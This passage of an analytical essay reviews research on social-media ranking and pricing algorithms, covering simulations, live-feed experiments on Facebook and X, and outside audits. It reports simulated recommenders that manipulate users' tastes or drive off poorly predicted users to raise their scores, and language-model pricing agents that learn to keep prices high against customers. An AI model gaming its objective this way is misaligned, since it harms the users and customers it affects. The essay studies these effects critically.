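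Krueger and his co-authors also simulated a news site. Seeing an article made users more interested in its topic, and users who disliked what they saw visited less often. When the researchers selected recommenders for accurate predictions, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests changed faster and by more, and the mix of users also changed faster. A recommender can therefore raise its accuracy by driving away the users it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. Russell's claim leaves out this possibility.

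*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) formally defines the problem. A recommender exploits "user tampering" if, in some situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend in a world where recommendations could not affect users' preferences. This definition excludes a system that changes people only as a side effect of showing them what they like.

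Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea with Q-learning and five simulated users, ranging from strongly left-wing to strongly right-wing. Each user received 30 recommendations from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. They assumed that seeing the opposing side's articles made partisan users more likely to click on their own side's. With left-wing users, the program used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their politics, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they seldom clicked. In the second half it switched to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but didn't try to shift the centrist, because that would not have increased his clicks.

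A much simpler program earned similar rewards. It recommended sources at random for the first third of the session and then kept to whichever had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training repeatedly produced the manipulative strategy even though it earned hardly more. An operator who noticed the manipulation could therefore have stopped it with almost no loss of reward. A real platform in that position could not blame competition for its failure to act.

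Correction involved a larger trade-off in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote. Simulated users with certain tastes made more consistent choices, so a recommender could increase engagement by moving users towards those tastes. The researchers compared a recommender that maximised immediate engagement with one that maximised long-term engagement. They also trained versions that were penalised for recommending items that did not suit the user's original tastes, or the tastes the user would have developed from random recommendations, a rough stand-in for having no recommender.

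| Recommender | Engagement | Fit with original tastes | Fit with tastes after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step ahead | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| One step ahead, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 |
| Long horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon system had the most engagement, but it shifted people's preferences so much that its recommendations would not have suited their original ones. The one-step system shifted preferences in the same direction, but less. The penalty cut the long-horizon system's engagement from 7.49 to 5.28, or by about 30%. Carroll and his colleagues describe the engagement lost through the penalty as slight, but few companies would consider a 30% drop slight. With the penalty, the one-step system did better on all three measures, though the researchers warn that its behaviour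 was somewhat arbitrary.

They also tried to predict these changes before deployment. They trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, then used it to estimate how tastes would develop under a different recommender. The estimates were imperfect, but they ranked the long-horizon systems correctly. Platforms have similar records, although real people are harder to model. If the method worked on them, a company could no longer claim that it couldn't foresee how a new feed would change its users.

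### The company inside the loop

One objection is that many deployed ranking algorithms do not optimize for the long term. Facebook's 2018 formula and X's current one, for example, do not count the clicks a viewer might make next month if a post changes their tastes.

Some platforms do use longer horizons. Carroll and colleagues cite work by YouTube and Meta on recommenders trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise reward over time, and they report that such systems brought significant gains in performance. A company can also supply the long horizon itself, by choosing between short-sighted rankers in A/B tests. In the example above, suppose a company tests a ranker that favours broad items against one that favours narrow items because its weights differ. After five items the broad ranker is ahead, but after 50 the narrow one has 47% more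 clicks. If the company waits for the longer result and launches the winner, it gets the feed that a program with a long horizon would have produced, even though both rankers have short ones.

Applying Krueger and colleagues' result to companies is an inference, because they did not study A/B tests. Their selection process was automatic and ran many times on the same population of programs, whereas a company runs fewer rounds and people can reject the winner. They weakened the incentive by repeatedly moving programs between environments, so that each inherited the effects of another's choices. A company that reassigns its users at random for every new test does something similar. A long test keeps each user with the same version, so the version's score reflects how it has changed that user. However, moving programs around worked in the simple tests but not on the simulated news site. Platforms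 also need long tests to discover other harms, such as the damage done by too many notifications.

If the company does the selecting, the loss-of-control and owner-interest accounts can both be partly right. As with the feed that grows angrier over hundreds of tests, people at the company choose the measure, but nobody has to want users' tastes to narrow or even know that they have changed. *Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) likewise treats human selection and reinforcement learning as two ways for an operator to improve the same metric.

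Carvalho simulated a society in which people either cooperate with their neighbours or exploit them, and use a recommender to replace neighbours who exploit them. He counted each replacement as engagement. A recommender that introduced people to exploiters kept them coming back for replacements, until everyone had become an exploiter. Recommenders trained to maximise engagement usually left the society worse off than those trained to promote cooperation. Competition between recommenders generally improved outcomes, which fits poorly with the version of the structural account that blames competition. However, his simulated users could gain from a choice of recommenders, whereas people on a real network often stay because their friends are there.

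None of these simulations shows that deployed recommenders change people's tastes for gain. Carroll and his colleagues wrote in 2022 that the extent of manipulative influence in practice had yet to be measured, though they cited earlier studies in which changes to what people saw affected their behaviour, moods, beliefs and preferences. Experiments on live feeds have since measured effects on users' attitudes, which tests whether a feed changes people at all. To support Russell's full claim, researchers would also have to show that the changed users engage more and that the platform's training or testing favoured the ranker for that reason. Outsiders can rarely check this last step because the company holds the records of its tests.

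### Harm from a well-chosen goal

All of these recommenders pursued a goal other than the user's good, but giving them a better goal might not be enough. In *Can Probabilistic Feedback Drive User Impacts in Online Platforms?*, Dai, Flanigan and colleagues (2024) analysed a platform whose only aim is to show each user what is best for that user. The platform has to learn what is best from users' reactions, and some posts draw reactions more often than others of the same quality. For example, a controversial post may prompt a comment every second time someone sees it, and an equally good educational post every tenth time.

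Dai and her colleagues proved that standard kinds of learning algorithm handle this difference in opposite ways. All the algorithms they considered eventually do about as well, on average, as always showing the best post. But if a post starts to draw more reactions, some show it more often, some less often and some about equally often. For example, an algorithm that keeps showing a post until it has collected enough reactions will favour posts that draw few. One that favours posts with frequent reactions may fill the feed with controversy, although nobody asked for it and the platform has no reason to prefer it.

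This is a clearer example of unchosen harm than Russell's, because the operator doesn't gain from it. The operator should also lose little by correcting it if another algorithm serves users about equally well in the long run and spreads less controversy. But the operator has to measure how often each kind of post appears, because its usual measure of success will be about the same for both algorithms.

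### Simulated networks with the ranking removed

*Can We Fix Social Media?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) tests whether familiar problems of social networks can arise without a sophisticated ranking algorithm. It uses a language model to simulate 500 users, with profiles based on respondents to an American election survey. Over 10,000 steps, these users could post about the news, repost what others wrote and follow each other.

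The network soon divided along party lines. About 92% of follows stayed within the user's own political group. The top 10% of users had 75 to 80% of all followers, and 10% of posts received 90% of reposts. More partisan users also had slightly more followers, but the average correlation was 0.11, which accounts for only about 1% of the variation in follower numbers. In one of the five runs, the correlation almost disappeared.

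Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms. But their basic model contains a simple one. Half of each user's timeline came from people he followed, and half was popular posts by people he did not. The better test is the version that replaced the popular posts with recent ones. The division between parties did not shrink, so in this model it does not depend on ranking by popularity. Inequality in followers fell sharply. The most-followed user had 56 followers on average instead of 203, and the Gini coefficient for followers, which is 0 if everyone has the same number and approaches 1 if one person has them all, fell from 0.83 to 0.51. But the link between partisanship and influence became stronger.

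The simulation therefore supports the structural account of political sorting and, more weakly, of the advantage of partisan users. It also suggests that ranking by popularity causes much of the inequality, and a platform's staff can change the ranking.

Removing popular posts was one of six changes that Larooij and Törnberg tried, none of which improved every outcome. They tested each change in a more extreme form than a real platform would probably accept. Showing people more posts from the other party had little effect, because they kept engaging with their own side. Hiding follower and repost counts, or users' profiles, did not help much either. Favouring posts that scored well for empathy and reasoning reduced the share of follows within political groups from 92% to about 87% and weakened the partisan advantage, but it concentrated attention on fewer posts.

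These results depend on whether a language model behaves like the people it imitates. Two other models produced the same general patterns, so the results are not peculiar to one model. But all these models learn from text people have written, and much of it probably comes from platforms with ranked feeds. A simulated user may repost angry partisan messages because real users learned to do so on those platforms. Removing the ranking from the simulation would not remove that habit, and the researchers might then attribute it to human nature when earlier algorithms had encouraged it.

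### Prices that rise without instructions

Pricing algorithms test the accounts differently because the harm to customers, who pay too much, is also the operator's gain. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari, Denicolò and Pastorello showed that programs using Q-learning could learn to keep prices high without being told to. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer repeated the experiment with language models in the same simulated market.

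Two firms sell similar products that each cost 1 to make. If each firm sets the price that is best for it given the other's price, both charge about 1.47, and with 100 potential customers each earns about 22 per period. If a single owner controlled both firms, it would charge about 1.92 and earn about 34 from each. These higher prices are hard to sustain because either firm can gain by undercutting. A firm that cuts to 1.66 while its rival stays at 1.92 earns about 41 that period. If the rival then cuts its price too and both firms fall back to 22, the first firm loses its gain of about 7 within one period of the price war. A program that learns to expect retaliation will therefore keep its price up.

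The Q-learning programs adopted strategies of this kind, punishing a price cut for several periods and then gradually returning to higher prices. But they needed long, costly training, and a competitor could easily exploit them, so critics doubted that real firms would use them. Language models need no such training. Fish and her colleagues told each one, in ordinary language, to maximise its firm's long-run profit. They did not mention collusion or price wars, or tell it that its rival was also a computer program. The two programs could see each other's prices but had no other way to communicate.

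Both firms' prices settled above the competitive level, but how far above depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. Programs that received a further reminder to protect profits charged more, and their combined profits came close to those of a monopoly. Programs whose instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more units charged less, though still more than the competitive price.

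The researchers could also investigate why, because each program wrote plans for its next decision. Some of these plans contained warnings against starting a price war. When Fish and her colleagues went back to an earlier point in the simulation and replaced a program's plans with such a warning, the program set substantially higher prices. The main results also held when the firms used different pricing programs, and with GPT-5.2, a more recent model. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found related behaviour in a market where firms chose how much of several products to sell. The programs divided the market between them instead of competing over every product.

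These programs were under control in the ordinary sense, since their firms asked for profit and got it. In Korinek and Balwit's terms, they were directly aligned but socially misaligned. The loss-of-control account fits poorly because the operators lost nothing. The owner-interest account correctly identifies who benefits, but there was no plan to collude, and nobody at either firm had to decide to overcharge or make an agreement with the rival. Customers suffer because the programs have learned not to compete, so intense competition doesn't explain the harm either.

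Asking whether the firms could correct the harm is more useful here than looking for a plan. They could lower prices by rewording a few lines of instructions, and they could predict the effect by running the same kind of simulation. Their staff may not know that the wording matters, but they have little reason to find out while profits are high.

### From a simulated harm to a real one

A model can refute the claim that somebody must have planned a harm, because one counterexample is enough. The pricing experiments provide one for high prices. Models are much weaker evidence that the same process caused a particular harm on a real platform, because researchers often build part of the result into them. Three teams acknowledged doing this. Krueger and colleagues programmed their simulated users to change their interests, Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that opposing articles polarise people, and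 Carroll and colleagues chose conditions in which a far-sighted recommender would gain from manipulation.

Carroll and his colleagues found manipulation in simulated recommender systems with simulated users, a qualification that is easily lost. CITRIS, a University of California research institute with which Russell and Dragan are affiliated, announced the results by saying that certain recommender systems "try to manipulate user preferences, beliefs, mood and psychological state".

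Simulations can still help researchers decide what to test on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) compares possible changes to a feed in simulation first, because live studies are slow and expensive and platforms increasingly restrict researchers' access. A change that fails in a simulation might still work on people, so this screening can also discard good ideas.

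In pricing, the conditions that the models assume are becoming more common. Fish and colleagues report that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace, have adopted generative AI pricing tools. They also cite a 2026 study by Adams and colleagues, which found that firms that adopted AI pricing went on to increase their markups faster. Collusion between algorithms would produce this result, but so would software that is better at finding customers who will pay more. Firms that already expected to raise their prices may also have been keener to buy the software.

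## Experiments on live feeds

Experiments on live feeds replace simulated users with real ones. Most work like the platforms' own A/B tests, but the participants are volunteers, and the researchers also survey them about their opinions. In the simplest experiments, researchers turn off the ranking and show people posts in chronological order.

### Switching the ranking off on Facebook and Instagram

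In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) report an experiment conducted with Meta's cooperation during the 2020 American election. They moved a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed for three months and compared them with users who kept the usual ranking.

People used the platforms less when their feeds were chronological instead of ranked. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics reports in *First Four Papers from US 2020 Facebook & Instagram Research Election Study* (2023) that participants who kept the usual feed spent 73% more time on the platform each day than the average American user, while those with the chronological feed spent 37% more, so the chronological feed cut use by about a fifth. Participants in both groups were unusually heavy users.

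The mix of posts people saw also changed. On Facebook, uncivil posts, which had made up about 3.2% of the feed, fell by 43%. But posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 69%, from about 2.6% of the feed to 4.4%, and political posts rose by 15%. Facebook's ranking had apparently been limiting the spread of some of the material that critics accuse it of promoting.

Guess and his colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in political knowledge, polarisation over issues, or affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the opposing party.

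Other experiments in the same project changed only part of the feed, with similar results. Removing reshared posts from Facebook feeds cut political news by more than half and posts from untrustworthy sources by 31%. It did not significantly affect polarisation, but participants knew less about the news afterwards, probably because reshares had also brought them reliable reporting. Showing people fewer posts from politically like-minded sources did not measurably change their attitudes either.

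The project was still producing results in July 2026. In *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues (2026) reported that cutting exposure to untrustworthy sources by about 70% for several months had no measurable effect on many outcomes, even among people who had previously seen a lot of content from them. Most users had seen little of it before the experiment. If these sources made up 2.6% of the feed, as in the chronological experiment, the cut removed fewer than two posts in a hundred.

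Talia Jomini Stroud and Joshua Tucker, who led the academic side of the project, suggested several reasons why attitudes did not change. Three months may have been too short, and people also get information elsewhere. The platforms had also existed for many years before the experiment, and if a feed had already changed people's politics, switching it off in 2020 would not necessarily reverse the change.

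### The emergency measures

After the election, while Guess and his colleagues were still running their study, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to the news feed ranking they used for comparison, to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (2024), Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues pointed out that the published study had not accounted for these changes, which they said systematically reduced the amount of misinformation.

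For part of the experiment, the comparison group probably had a cleaner feed than usual. This may have made the chronological feed look worse than it would have in an ordinary month. It also means the finding on attitudes is partly about a feed Facebook had already toned down, though nobody outside the company can say by how much. Tech Policy Press' *We know a little about Meta's break glass measures* quotes critics who complain that the public does not know the timing or effects of most of the 63 emergency changes Facebook made to the feed in 2020.

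The critics also questioned Meta's role in the research. Meta had agreed not to reject a proposed study except for legal, privacy or practical reasons, and the academics had the final say over what they published. But the company funded the 2023 study and supplied 12 of its co-authors, according to University College Dublin, where one of the critics works. Courthouse News reported that Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said the researchers had not widely discussed the emergency changes, although Facebook had announced them publicly. Meta said it had been forthcoming about them.

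This episode is clearer evidence on the correction test than the experiment is. Facebook wanted less misinformation in its feed after the election, changed the ranking and got less, so it is hard to argue that the company had no means of reducing it. Anthony Paik, one of the critics, concluded that platforms can limit misinformation but may have no financial incentive to do so. Meta could reply that making the measures permanent might have achieved little, because the later experiment found no change in beliefs when people saw far less misinformation. That reply depends on experiments that lasted a few months, while the rest of the network operated as before.

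### Switching the ranking on at X

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested the effects of switching users from a chronological feed to a ranked one and the reverse. X let users choose between the ranked "For you" feed, which was the default, and a chronological feed of the accounts they followed, so the researchers could run the experiment without the company's help. They recruited active American users through the polling firm YouGov in July 2023, recorded which feed each person already used, and randomly assigned everyone to one of the two. They paid participants to stay on the assigned feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

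At the start, 76% of participants were using the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The experiment therefore produced four groups, and the table gives the percentage of each group that fitted the description. The account figures cover only participants who let the researchers see whom they followed.

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched to ranked | Stayed ranked | Switched to chronological |
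|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used X no less than before | 76.8 | 82.1 | 80.5 | 78.9 |
| Shared Republican policy priorities | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Thought investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6 | 25.2 | 23.4 | 22.4 |
| Had a negative view of Volodymyr Zelensky | 33.4 | 40.9 | 41.0 | 40.2 |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0 | 11.7 | 9.8 | 10.0 |

Switching the ranking on changed all of these figures. Agreement with Republican priorities, such as putting inflation, immigration and crime first, rose by 4.7 percentage points. Switching it off had no significant effect on any of them.

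Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current events into one measure. Switching the ranking on moved this measure 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If opinions follow a bell curve, this would move someone in the middle of the chronological group to a position more conservative than about 55% of that group. The shift is small for one person, but it took only seven weeks. The estimate includes everyone assigned to a feed, even the roughly 15% who did not report keeping to it most of the time.

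Participants' party identification and affective polarisation did not change. The shift in opinions seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats barely changed, but the sample was too small to establish this reliably.

### What stays after the ranking goes

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference between the effects of switching the ranked feed on and switching it off to the accounts people follow. The ranked feed showed participants posts by strangers, including conservative activists, and some participants began to follow them. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a person follows, so someone who returns to it still sees posts by the activists they found through the ranked feed.

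The researchers checked this by looking at the chronological feeds of people who had spent the experiment on the ranked feed. A chronological feed depends on whom a person follows, and X's ranking doesn't directly affect it. About 24% of the posts in these feeds came from conservative accounts, compared with about 15% for people who had never switched. There had been no such difference before the experiment. The estimated increase of 9 percentage points, or 60%, comes from the small group who installed the researchers' browser extension, and its confidence interval runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

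This loss of control is unusual because X can stop ranking posts in an afternoon, but users will still follow the new accounts and may keep the opinions they formed. The company could ask people to review the accounts they follow, or show those accounts less often, but it would then be interfering with choices that users made themselves. The lasting effect would please an owner who wanted the political shift, but an operator who regretted the shift could not undo much of it by turning off the ranking.

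Persistent effects can also mislead a company testing what its feed does. If it switches the ranking off for some long-standing users and sees no change in their politics after two months, the ranking may never have influenced them, or it may have done so years earlier. The test can't distinguish these explanations. The same problem affects the Meta experiment, whose participants had used ranked feeds before it began. The experiment is good evidence that attitudes do not depend on continued exposure to the ranking, but not that the ranking never affected them.

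Experiments that take people off a platform altogether offer some support for this explanation, because they also cut people off from the accounts they follow. Gauthier and colleagues cite one in which leaving Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarisation. In another, leaving it before the 2020 election appeared to reduce support for Trump, though that result did not meet the researchers' own threshold for statistical significance.

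A weakness of this explanation is that people had chosen their original feeds, and those on the chronological feed had actively rejected the default. They were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more interested in serious news. Reweighting the data for these differences did not change the results, but the two groups may also have differed in ways the survey did not measure, such as how much they like to control what they read. Perhaps the ranked feed influences people who like that control but has never influenced those who accept the default, in which case switching it off for them would change nothing.

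The table counts somewhat against this alternative. After seven weeks on the ranked feed, the people who had switched to it resembled those who had used it all along. On Zelensky the two groups were almost identical, at 40.9% and 41.0%, while those who stayed on the chronological feed were at 33.4%. If the ranking had never affected the default users, this similarity would be a coincidence. That is possible, because these are raw averages for groups that differed from the start.

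Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) goes further, saying that the effects persist even after users return to a chronological feed. But Gauthier and colleagues did not follow anyone onto the ranked feed and back off it. The people whose opinions shifted were still on the ranked feed when the study ended, and those who left it had joined it before the study began. A direct test would switch the ranking on for chronological users, switch it off again and survey them several months later.

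### Why the feed leaned right

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that each user would have seen on each feed, for a total of more than 268,000 posts per feed. A language model then classified the posts by political leaning and type of author. The table shows the percentage of posts in each category. The categories overlap, since a post by an activist can also count as conservative.

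| Type of post | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6 | 17.1 |
| Liberal | 32.0 | 33.0 |
| By conservative activists | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| By liberal activists | 12.9 | 16.1 |
| By conservative news outlets | 3.2 | 1.3 |
| By liberal news outlets | 8.5 | 3.7 |
| By any news outlet | 26.7 | 11.3 |
| By entertainment accounts | 42.4 | 51.6 |

Gauthier and colleagues compared each user's two feeds and estimated that the ranking increased conservative posts by about 20% and liberal posts by 3%. For the average user, this meant about three more conservative posts and one more liberal post in every hundred. The ranking reduced posts from news outlets by 58%. Liberal posts still outnumbered conservative ones on both feeds, because the sample contained more than twice as many Democrats as Republicans.

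The tilt could have come from the owner. The experiment began more than six months after Elon Musk bought the company and about a year before he endorsed Trump. Gauthier and colleagues write that the effects depend on the owner's preferences, but their experiment covered only one owner, so it could not test this. They also cite an earlier audit that found that Twitter's algorithm favoured the political right before Musk bought the company.

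Engagement could also explain the tilt. Posts on the ranked feed averaged 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 on the chronological one. In *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), published by Science Media Centre Spain, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argued that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, which in this case happened to be more conservative. The sociologist Celia Díaz Catalán said that when the ranking pushes news outlets down, more radical voices fill the gap, and if the most active of these are conservative, they will gain the most.

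The detailed figures fit ranking by engagement fairly well. Activists on both sides gained, conservatives by about a third and liberals by about a quarter, while news outlets on both sides lost more than half of their share. A simple rule favouring conservatives would not push conservative news down so far. But these averages could hide a small bonus for some conservative accounts, which the experiment could not detect.

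To separate the explanations, a researcher would need to compare liberal and conservative posts that the model predicted a user would find equally engaging. If the conservative posts still ranked higher, something other than predicted engagement must have raised them. Only X has those predictions. Even a clear result would not show what the owner wanted, because an owner who liked the conservative tilt could get it by leaving the engagement ranking alone.

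The comparison with Facebook weakens one version of the structural account. Facebook's ranking in 2020 showed people less political content than a chronological feed, while X's ranking in 2023 showed them more. Both companies ranked largely by engagement, but they made different choices about the details and got opposite results. Differences between the platforms' users may explain part of the contrast, but it is hard to attribute all of it to how people behave on any ranked feed.

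### Moving hostile posts up and down

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) tested a single change to the feed, whereas switching a whole ranking on or off changes hundreds of things at once. The researchers wrote a browser extension that intercepted a user's "For You" feed on X, sent the posts to a language model for scoring and rearranged them before they appeared. The process took about three seconds.

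The model checked posts for eight attitudes that earlier research had identified as threats to democracy, such as hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A political post counted as hostile if it expressed at least four of them. Hostile posts made up about a tenth of what participants saw before the experiment.

In a 2024 preprint, Piccardi and colleagues report two parallel experiments they ran in July and August 2024 with 1,256 people in total. In one, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, so participants saw 91% fewer of them than a control group. In the other, it inserted hostile posts that agreed with the participant's politics, taken from other participants' feeds, and raised exposure by 23%. Each change lasted a week.

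Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts became 2.1 degrees warmer than the control group, and those who saw more became 2.5 degrees colder. The intervals for these effects, 0.15 to 4.06 and 0.17 to 4.79, only just exclude zero. But the effects went in opposite directions, as the hypothesis predicted, and ratings collected within the feed showed the same pattern. The researchers compare each shift to about three years of change in American public opinion. Participants also reported less anger and sadness while reading the calmer feed, but not when asked afterwards about the whole week. Nobody knows how long the change in warmth lasted.

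The study is more direct evidence that hostile posts cause polarisation than that social media algorithms do, though Scientific American called it compelling evidence of the latter. The researchers changed how many hostile posts people saw, but did not compare X's ranked feed with an unranked one. Gauthier and colleagues made that comparison and found no effect on affective polarisation. They surveyed people after seven weeks, and the ranked feed also changed much else, including the amount of entertainment, so a small effect of hostile posts may have faded by then or been masked by the other changes.

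For the correction test, the important result is how a calmer feed affects engagement. Piccardi and colleagues found no statistically significant change in visits, time spent, likes or reposts, and they think any effect would be small. Their figures leave more room for doubt. Participants who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46% of what they saw, compared with 0.74% in the control group, a difference of more than a third. Daily visits were about 3% lower, at 1.49 compared with 1.53. Differences of this size could easily be chance in a sample of 727 people, but a platform could find out whether they were real by running the same test on millions of users. Facebook had weakened its "bad for the world" model because people opened the app less often. The experiment shows that a fix exists, but it does not rule out a loss of engagement.

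### What people engage with and what they say they want

Platforms often defend engagement ranking as giving people what they want. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested this claim by asking 806 Twitter users in February 2023 about the first ten tweets that the engagement ranking had picked for them and the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order and said how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see others like it.

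The ranked tweets were angrier than the chronological ones, and the difference was largest for political tweets, at 0.75 standard deviations. The ranked tweets were also more partisan and more hostile to the other side, each by 0.24 standard deviations. After reading them, people felt worse about their political opponents. Overall, participants liked the ranked tweets very slightly more than the chronological ones, so the claim that the ranking ignores what people want is too strong. But they liked the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets.

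Earlier tests at Twitter had found that the ranking made people spend more time on the service. So with political tweets, the company kept people on the service longer by showing them tweets they said they did not want. This fits the owner-interest account if the company knew that people did not want these tweets. It fits equally well with Lerman's argument that systems trained on behaviour learn people's quick reactions rather than their considered judgements.

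Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed of the ten tweets each person said they wanted most. It was less angry and less partisan, mainly because it dropped tweets from the other side and tweets attacking the reader's side. Attacks on the reader's opponents remained about as common. Lerman attributes much of the harm to automatic reactions, but people who stopped to consider each tweet also preferred their own side. A company that ranked posts by users' stated wishes instead of engagement might therefore get a calmer feed that is just as one-sided.

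When the researchers changed the formula slightly, breaking ties between equally popular tweets by preferring the less hostile ones, hostility towards opponents fell sharply without pushing out the other side's tweets. They had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. They measured reactions to single tweets straight after reading, so they cannot say whether these feelings last.

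Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, let users choose the ranking formula. The team, from Michigan, Stanford, MIT and Johns Hopkins, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, such as caring, tradition, achievement and wealth. A language model scored each post from 0 to 6 on how strongly it expressed each value. Users gave each value a weight between −1 and 1, and the software ranked posts by the weighted sum of their value scores, as platforms do with clicks.

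In a first experiment, 141 people compared their normal X feed with one ranked by a value they considered important, without knowing which was which. They correctly identified the re-ranked feed 76% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Everyone recognised a feed ranked by concern for nature, but people did no better than chance with one ranked by avoiding upsetting others.

A second experiment gave 250 people a slider for each value. The average correlation between the order of the feeds they produced and X's order was only 0.06, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. If there are no ties, only about 53% of pairs of posts appeared in the same order in both rankings. The more values people adjusted, the harder they found it to recognise the result as their own.

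These experiments tested whether people could recognise a feed, so they do not show whether it improved anyone's mood or politics, or whether people would keep using it. Whoever sets the weights can also use the method to promote their own values, and the researchers acknowledge that a platform or a government could do this.

Outsiders have therefore reordered X's feed in several ways, using a browser extension and a commercial language model. This is strong evidence against the claim that nobody knows how to change what a feed promotes, but weaker evidence that the change would still work across a whole platform. In each case the researchers rearranged posts for a few hundred people, and the users who wrote those posts had no reason to notice. If X adopted the hostility score for everyone, users would have a reason to learn how it works. A post counts as hostile if it expresses four of the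 eight attitudes, so users could keep their reach by expressing only three.

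## Audits from outside and changes of ownership

If a feed serves its owner's politics, it should change when an owner with different politics takes over. Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter (now X) in October 2022 lets researchers look for such a change by comparing the feed before and after. Most have had to work from outside the company, which has restricted their access to data since Musk took over.

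### How outsiders audit a feed

An audit records what a platform shows people and compares it with what they would otherwise have seen. Some researchers create test accounts, known as sock puppets, and control what each one does. *Echo Chambers in the Age of Algorithms* (2024) used 20 such accounts on Twitter, in matched pairs. Both accounts in a pair first followed the same candidate for the US Senate, but only one then used Twitter's suggestions about whom else to follow. In this test, at least, the recommender weakened echo chambers. The accounts that ignored its suggestions ended up with more uniform networks, as Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) note in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*.

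A test account has only the habits its creator gives it, so its feed may look little like a real person's. The feed also reflects what the platform's recommendation model has learned from other users. If a new account is shown mostly right-wing posts, the company may favour them, or similar users may have clicked on them.

Other researchers ask volunteers to donate data, usually through a browser extension. Gauthier and colleagues used one to save each user's ranked and chronological feeds. This method shows how ranking changes real people's feeds, but volunteers are seldom typical, and an extension that runs only on desktop computers misses what people see on their phones.

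Public counts of views, likes and reposts are easier to collect, and they cover long periods, including months before anyone planned an audit. But a view count does not show how many people saw a post because of the ranking and how many because they follow the author.

All these methods are better at finding accounts that dominate a feed than accounts the platform has quietly demoted. Narayanan explains in his essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that a demoted post still appears in followers' feeds, only lower down. Reach also varies so much from post to post that a low figure isn't suspicious. And a platform can change its ranking halfway through an audit without telling anyone.

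### Twitter's own measurements before the sale

The best evidence about Twitter's feed before Musk comes from inside the company. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on a chronological one. *Algorithmic amplification of politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Ktena and colleagues, 2021) compared 11.6 million accounts in this group with 46.5 million that had the ranked feed.

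The researchers counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on the screen for half a second. To measure a party's amplification, they counted how many people in each group saw at least one tweet by its politicians on a given day. The ranked group was four times as large, so if 1,000 people in the chronological group saw one, 4,000 in the ranked group would be expected to see one without amplification. If 6,000 did, the amplification was 50%.

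Between April and August 2020, the ranking increased the reach of all the parties studied. In six of the seven countries, it helped the main right-wing party more than the main left-wing one. The gap was widest in Canada, where the Conservatives gained 167% and the Liberals 43%, and in the United Kingdom, where the Conservatives gained 176% and Labour 112%. In Germany, the difference was not statistically significant.

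Yet when Huszár and his colleagues measured politicians individually, they found no significant link between party and amplification. The party and individual results can differ because a party's reach counts each viewer once, even if that viewer sees several of its politicians. Suppose two parties each have two politicians, and each politician reaches 100 people on the chronological feed, with no overlap. The ranking doubles each politician's audience to 200. If one party's politicians now reach the same 200 people, its total reach is unchanged, while if the other party's politicians still reach different people, its total reach doubles to 400. Part of the right's advantage may therefore have come from less overlap between its politicians' audiences rather than greater amplification of individual politicians.

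The other results don't suggest an operator with a political plan either. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones. A company trying to please governments would have favoured the parties in power, but the ranking favoured the governing Conservatives in the United Kingdom and the opposition Conservatives in Canada. Among American news outlets, the right's advantage was marginal, and its size depended on which media bias ratings the researchers used.

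Huszár and colleagues said the cause needed further study, but suggested that parties might use Twitter in different ways, which would fit the structural account. Most of the researchers worked for Twitter, but the company had no obvious reason to invent a bias in its own product. Their figures are probably too low, because people on the chronological feed still saw tweets that users of the ranked feed had found and passed on.

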